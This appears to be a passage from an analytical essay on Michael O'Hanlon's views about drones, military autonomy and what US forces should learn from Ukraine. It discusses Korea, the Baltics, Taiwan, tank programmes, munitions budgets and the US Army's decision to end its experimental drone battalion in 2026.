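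The reason for using autonomy affects which decisions machines take over first. If people are too slow, machines will probably take over tasks like shooting down incoming missiles, where a person has only seconds to react. If the problem is a broken link to the operator, they will take over at the end of a drone's flight, perhaps long after a person has chosen the target. A longer cable or a better radio would also help against jamming, but wouldn't make people react faster.

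General Selva's estimate that a robot able to decide whom to kill might be about a decade away has held up fairly well. Ten years later, Valle reported that full autonomy might be technically possible. That doesn't establish whether armies will use it widely, and O'Hanlon's forecast runs for another 14 years.

It would be hard to prove him wrong even then. He wrote that machines would "in some cases" get the authority to use force, so a single example might be enough to prove him right. Read loosely, the prediction was true before he made it, because some warships already had guns that could automatically fire at incoming missiles. His broad grades are even harder to test, because he doesn't say in the forecast how many new tasks a "revolutionary" technology must make possible, or how important they must be. A prediction of slow progress in armour can also come true in a war where tanks can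 barely move, because it is about how fast armour improves, not whether tanks are still useful.

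## What does he think US forces should learn from Ukraine?

O'Hanlon's advice depends on where US forces fight next. He thinks drones have transformed combat along a static front, so US forces should copy more from Ukraine for a war with such a front than for one without. He discussed Korea, the Baltic states and Taiwan in the August 2026 interview. Laird's summary is the main source for his views on all three.

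### Korea

O'Hanlon thinks Korea is where a US war would most resemble the one in Ukraine. Both sides have spent decades heavily fortifying a known border, so a defender would know where to put its drones.

Korea's demilitarised zone is also only about 160 miles long, roughly a quarter of the length of the Ukrainian front. An army there with as many drones as Ukraine made in 2025 could use almost 70 per mile per day, compared with 18 in Ukraine.

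An armistice has kept the border between North and South Korea in place since 1953, but nobody knows whether the border would hold against a modern attack. Ukraine built up its drone force over years of fighting. South Korean and American troops might have only days, so they would need most of their drones, crews and jammers in place before a war began. O'Hanlon told ChinaTalk that the United States has about 30,000 troops in Korea, and that a large US force on an ally's territory would be in any major war there from the first day. The US troops in Korea probably have the most immediate reason to learn from Ukraine.

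### The Baltic states

In O'Hanlon's Baltic scenario, NATO responds to a Russian attack by going around the Russian flank through NATO territory or even through Ukraine. Drones would be less useful than in Ukraine, because Russia couldn't cover every route in advance and NATO jamming would cut the links to many of the drones it launched.

The scenario seems to depend on NATO counterattacking quickly, because a Russian army that had taken ground would start digging in and bringing up drones at once. If NATO needed several weeks to assemble its forces, it might face conditions closer to the Ukrainian front than to open country. Drones on fibre-optic cables would also be immune to the jamming.

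Some evidence suggests that drones can beat American troops without years of preparation. In spring 2026 Ukrainian soldiers played the enemy in an exercise in Germany and defeated a US brigade, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by the trade site DroneXL (2026). White (2026) explained in *How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing* that exercises at the Army's main training centre in Germany last 14 days, and that visiting units generally have to move across the area and seize objectives as well as defend them. If this exercise followed the usual pattern, the Ukrainians won without a long-frozen front. The result suggests that a US brigade could be in trouble long before a front freezes, but it doesn't refute O'Hanlon, because it was only one exercise and a training area may be small enough for drone crews to watch most of the approaches.

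Andreasen (2026), in *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, warned against dismissing Ukraine's lessons on the grounds that Americans would fight differently. He had lived in Kyiv and watched Ukrainians use drones, and he was sure the US Army would struggle in this kind of war. O'Hanlon doesn't dismiss the lessons, but an army that wanted to dismiss them could easily use his condition about static fronts as an excuse.

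### Taiwan

On Taiwan, O'Hanlon is mainly concerned with how well each side can see the other's forces. In the Gulf Wars, American radar aircraft could track enemy vehicles and guide strikes against them, and hardly anyone could do the same to American forces. Iran has since struck America's Gulf partners precisely, using surveillance that Russia helped provide, and China would presumably do better.

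He would jam the signals that Chinese satellites send to the ground, and use decoys and false radio emissions to confuse the remaining surveillance. He would also keep important forces far from the coast, beyond the reach of short-range drones, so China would have to send long-range reconnaissance aircraft. He would rely on submarines too, which he called "one of our great aces in the hole". He expects the ocean to stay opaque, as he did in the 1990s, and doesn't think quantum computing will change that soon.

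Jamming may be the least dependable part of this plan. Unlike decoys and distance, it generally requires a line of sight to the antenna on the ground, and China can put its antennas far inland.

O'Hanlon also thinks the United States has to protect its own networks. He told ChinaTalk that resilience matters at least as much as lethality, because he doubts that any enemy would attack because it thought America lacked firepower. He worries more that an enemy would attack because it expected a quick win. China might try to disable American command systems, ports and airfields for long enough to take Taiwan, much as Japan hoped in 1941 that destroying the Pacific fleet would give it time.

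Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, a defence research institute in London, is more sceptical about drones in a war with China. In *America's Drone Delusion*, a Foreign Affairs article, Bronk (2025) argued that cheap quadcopters do well in Ukraine because neither side controls the air and both lost too much armour early on to manoeuvre on a large scale. He expects advanced aircraft, ships and missiles to decide a Pacific war. He pointed out that China has the world's largest drone industry but gives priority to crewed aircraft and large warships. If the United States spends too heavily on drones, it could lose its "slim remaining edge" in the forces that would matter most.

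Bronk and O'Hanlon agree about why drones work so well in Ukraine, and Bronk accepts that the US Army is behind on small drones and especially on defences against them. They seem to differ over spending. In 2026 O'Hanlon supported most of a spending request that included $102.5 billion for drones and other new technology but only $14.4 billion for fighter jets and air superiority. Bronk warns against this kind of imbalance, although these figures exaggerate it because the regular budget also buys aircraft.

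Buzzard thinks the war's lessons are particularly important for the Indo-Pacific, but he may have different lessons in mind from Bronk. Bronk is asking which weapons would work against China, while Buzzard is impressed by how quickly Ukrainian engineers modify equipment after hearing from soldiers. US forces could learn to modify missiles and submarines that way, as well as drones.

The static-front test also leaves out the sea. Ukraine's Black Sea campaign is the part of the war that most resembles a fight over Taiwan. A Chinese invasion force would have to cross roughly 100 miles of water and could be vulnerable to the same mix of uncrewed boats and missiles. Laird's summary includes nothing from O'Hanlon about using boats this way. O'Hanlon may think they are unnecessary, because he said the United States had enough anti-ship weapons to "sink every ship in the Chinese amphibious fleet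 several times over". But those weapons would still have to get past Chinese defences.

### Should the Army keep its tanks?

O'Hanlon expects some future wars to involve movement, so he wants to keep the vehicles that make it possible. According to Laird, he is comfortable with the Army's plans to upgrade the M1 tank and with the competition to build the XM30, an armoured vehicle that will carry infantry into combat. He also supports the MV-75 Cheyenne, a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. He would use it to move troops but leave reconnaissance to drones. This is sensible because an expendable drone can carry a camera to scout, while an aircraft that moves troops must have people on board.

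American Rheinmetall, which makes military vehicles, sponsored the podcast, as Defense & Aerospace Report disclosed. The company stood to gain from one of the programmes O'Hanlon endorsed, the XM30, for which the Army had picked it as one of two finalists in 2023. There is no sign that the sponsorship influenced O'Hanlon, who was already predicting slow change in armour in 2000.

Benjamin Fernandes, an Army colonel, and Benjamin Jensen want much faster change. In CSIS's *Divesting the Past to Secure Tomorrow's Battlefield*, they proposed substantial cuts in crewed tanks and attack helicopters. They said that if the defence secretary couldn't wait for a full analysis, he should at least avoid spending heavily on upgrades. O'Hanlon gives the opposite advice on the M1.

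Much of Fernandes and Jensen's case is about transport. An M1 tank weighs more than 30 pickup trucks, so a C-17 cargo plane can carry only one. Most have to go by sea, which can easily take 30 days or more even if nobody attacks the ships. The tank is also too heavy for most bridges and travels about half a mile on a gallon of fuel. Apache attack helicopters are easier to carry, but modern anti-aircraft missiles make them increasingly vulnerable, and upgrades won't fix that. Fernandes and Jensen think uncrewed ground vehicles could match the M1's firepower at less than half the weight and cost, and a C-17 could carry two of them.

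O'Hanlon's point about static fronts doesn't resolve this problem and may even make it worse. If tanks are most useful while the front is still moving, tanks that take a month to arrive may come too late. This is a strong argument against relying on tanks based in the United States, but a weaker one against relying on those already in Europe or Korea.

Fernandes and Jensen acknowledged that robotic vehicles still need remote operators, which leaves them open to jamming, and O'Hanlon expects heavy jamming in the Baltics. A crew inside a tank can keep driving and shooting when the radio fails. Fernandes and Jensen hoped that better automation and tactics would solve this, and called for large simulations and experimental units before the Army committed itself. Until those tests show that robotic vehicles work under jamming, O'Hanlon's caution about giving up working equipment seems right for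 forces already overseas, though the case for upgrading every M1 is weaker.

### Munitions and who controls the money

O'Hanlon thinks the most urgent munitions shortage is in Ukraine, where people are dying because the country is running out of interceptors for ballistic missiles. According to Laird, O'Hanlon was much less worried that low American stocks would tempt China to invade Taiwan. He argued that Xi Jinping wouldn't start a war between nuclear powers just because the United States had used up half its Patriot interceptors.

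He still wants far more capacity to increase production rapidly in a crisis, because a war with China might last for years, while Pentagon war games tend to focus on the first few days or weeks. In a long war, how fast factories can replace munitions may matter more than how many are in storage at the start. O'Hanlon described the Pentagon's efforts so far as "small and medium-sized steps".

*A better way to spend $350 billion at the Pentagon*, which O'Hanlon wrote for Brookings in June, supports this. He argued that decades of copying private companies' just-in-time methods had left the country with "inadequate surge capacity for a crisis". President Trump had requested $1.15 trillion for defence in 2027, plus another $350 billion outside the normal annual process. The extra money included $113.1 billion for the defence industry, $47 billion for munitions and the $102.5 billion for drones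 and other technology. O'Hanlon thought most of it was worthwhile, but he called handing it over without the usual oversight "bad budgeting and bad democracy". He wanted to spread it over the rest of the decade so that Congress could review it every year.

The request also included money for a new class of battleship. At Brookings' July webinar *The FY 2027 Defense Budget* (2026), O'Hanlon briefly interrupted his moderating to object that the battleship would take scarce shipyard workers from submarines. This fits his view of Taiwan, where he is counting on submarines to stay hidden.

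Laird reports that by August O'Hanlon was proposing a compromise. Congress would loosen its detailed control over munitions and drones, which change quickly, but keep full control over slow, consequential programmes such as Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. There is a good case for this, because Ukrainian units modify drones within weeks, and a Congress that approved each model a year in advance would often be paying for obsolete ones. Golden Dome will take years to build, so Congress has time to examine it, and mistakes would be expensive to undo.

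Giving the Pentagon more flexibility is risky because drone spending is already vague. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute told the webinar that a single line of the request put $54 billion into autonomous warfare with very little detail about types, quantities or uses. O'Hanlon would presumably object to that too, since he complained in August about "ill-defined general money buckets". His compromise could work if Congress set the amount and purpose, let the Pentagon choose the models, and then checked what it had bought.

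### The drone battalion

In August 2026 the US Army decided to end its main experiment in learning from Ukraine. General Christopher LaNeve, its acting chief of staff, ordered a battalion of about 600 soldiers in Germany to stop specialising in drone warfare and return to airborne infantry duty.

Sources disagree about when the unit began because it started in two steps. Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe* that the Army gave an existing unit the task in November 2025. That unit became the 3rd Battalion, 504th Parachute Infantry Regiment, at a ceremony on 8 January 2026 (Lua, 2026, *1-91 CAV Reflags to 3-504 PIR During Ceremony at Grafenwoehr Training Area*).

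General Randy George, LaNeve's predecessor, had championed the battalion until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed him in April. DroneXL reported that O'Hanlon told The Wall Street Journal that George was beginning to understand how much Ukraine had changed close combat, and that any setback to George's work would be "deeply regretful and dangerous". In the podcast a week later, according to Laird, O'Hanlon didn't claim to know LaNeve's reasons. But he worried that new leaders often scrap a predecessor's project because it isn't theirs, and that "vendettas" among the Pentagon's civilian leaders were spreading to the generals.

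The Army called the change the end of an experiment. ABC News' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted a statement that the battalion would complete two exercises and pass on its findings "to inform force design and future experimentation". An unnamed official said the Army had always planned to reconsider the unit's future after those exercises, though most people had expected it to continue under George. LaNeve was also telling soldiers to focus on fundamentals such as readiness and small-unit tactics. But current and former officials told CBS News' *U.S. Army moves to end drone battalion* (2026) that the decision came amid tension between LaNeve and the officers behind the unit.

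An experimental unit is one of the few ways to find out how an army will combine new technologies, which O'Hanlon considers the hardest thing to forecast. Even Fernandes and Jensen, who want to replace tanks much sooner than O'Hanlon does, think the Army needs such units first. An experiment needn't be permanent, though, and one battalion couldn't teach the whole Army by itself. Toropin and Finley (2026) noted in *Senators say scrapping specialized Army drone unit ignored the fact* that George too had wanted drones in the hands of regular soldiers, not just specialists.

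On 1 September, three senators and a congressman, from both parties, wrote to the Army asking for the data and analysis behind the decision and whether the Pentagon's leadership had ordered it (Senator Shaheen's office, 2026). They pointed out that LaNeve had just told soldiers to "learn, innovate, and adapt faster", yet the Army had not announced who would take over the battalion's work. They asked for a briefing by 21 September. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, one of the letter's two recipients, resigned that week.

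The battalion's last big exercise, Saber Junction, ran until 13 September. The opposing force had 1,900 autonomous systems against its brigade, according to DroneXL (2026). In October the general in charge of Army training in Germany told a conference that the latest exercise had involved almost 2,000 drones, up from about 400, White reported. The Pentagon still plans to spend $1.1 billion on more than 300,000 small attack drones by early 2028. So the Army is not giving up on drones, but in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, Horowitz was concerned about whether it is serious about changing how it fights. As of early December, the Army doesn't appear to have published the battalion's findings or named another unit to continue its work.
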